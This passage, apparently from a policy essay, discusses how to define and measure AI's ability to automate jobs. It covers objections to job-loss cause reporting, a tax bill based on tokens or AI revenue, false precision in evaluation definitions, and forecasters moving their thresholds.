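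The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, objects to the requirement itself. Its *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares such rules with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct programme for workers who lost jobs to imports, whose restrictive conditions kept people from getting help. The objection is persuasive for benefits, because a worker owes the same rent regardless of why the job ended. Reports about causes are still worth collecting for research, where a wrong answer doesn't cost anyone their income.

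An official unemployment rate is harder to manipulate than employers' reports because it comes from a survey of households. Companies can more easily manipulate the tax they owe, so Casar's bill charges the higher of two amounts, one based on tokens and the other on AI revenue. A company with $1 billion in taxable AI revenue would owe at least $30 million, even if it redefined a token to lower its count.

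### False precision and moving goalposts

A twelve-part definition can make a rough estimate look exact. GDPval, for example, gave a precise measure of performance on self-contained tasks, but it did not measure whether AI could do whole jobs.

But vague wording hides the choices behind an estimate without making it any more accurate. In the worked example, readers can see that the result depends on two hours of checking a week, which they couldn't tell from "AI can do 10% of jobs." Evaluators can guard against false confidence by publishing a range and the results under several reasonable definitions. If AI passes in 60% of jobs under one definition and 45% under another, it has clearly met a 10% threshold. If the results are 14% and 6%, evaluators should report that the answer depends on the definition.

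A second objection is that people will redefine any threshold once AI reaches it. Newman describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test, a program passes it, and everyone decides the test never required intelligence. People sometimes loosen their tests too. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had estimated that AI able to automate coding would need a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate. After Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, he lowered that estimate to one year.

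Kokotajlo was revising his view of what the evidence would look like, as forecasters should when they learn something. Grading his earlier forecasts by the new requirement would be a mistake. If the definition is dated, anyone can still check the original prediction, even if everyone has lost interest in that threshold.

Rules are more vulnerable to last-minute changes, and no wording can entirely prevent such changes. A rule could require a company to publish its results under the old definition and to wait a year before using a looser one. The old safeguards would stay in force during that year, so the company would gain little by loosening the threshold just before it had to act.
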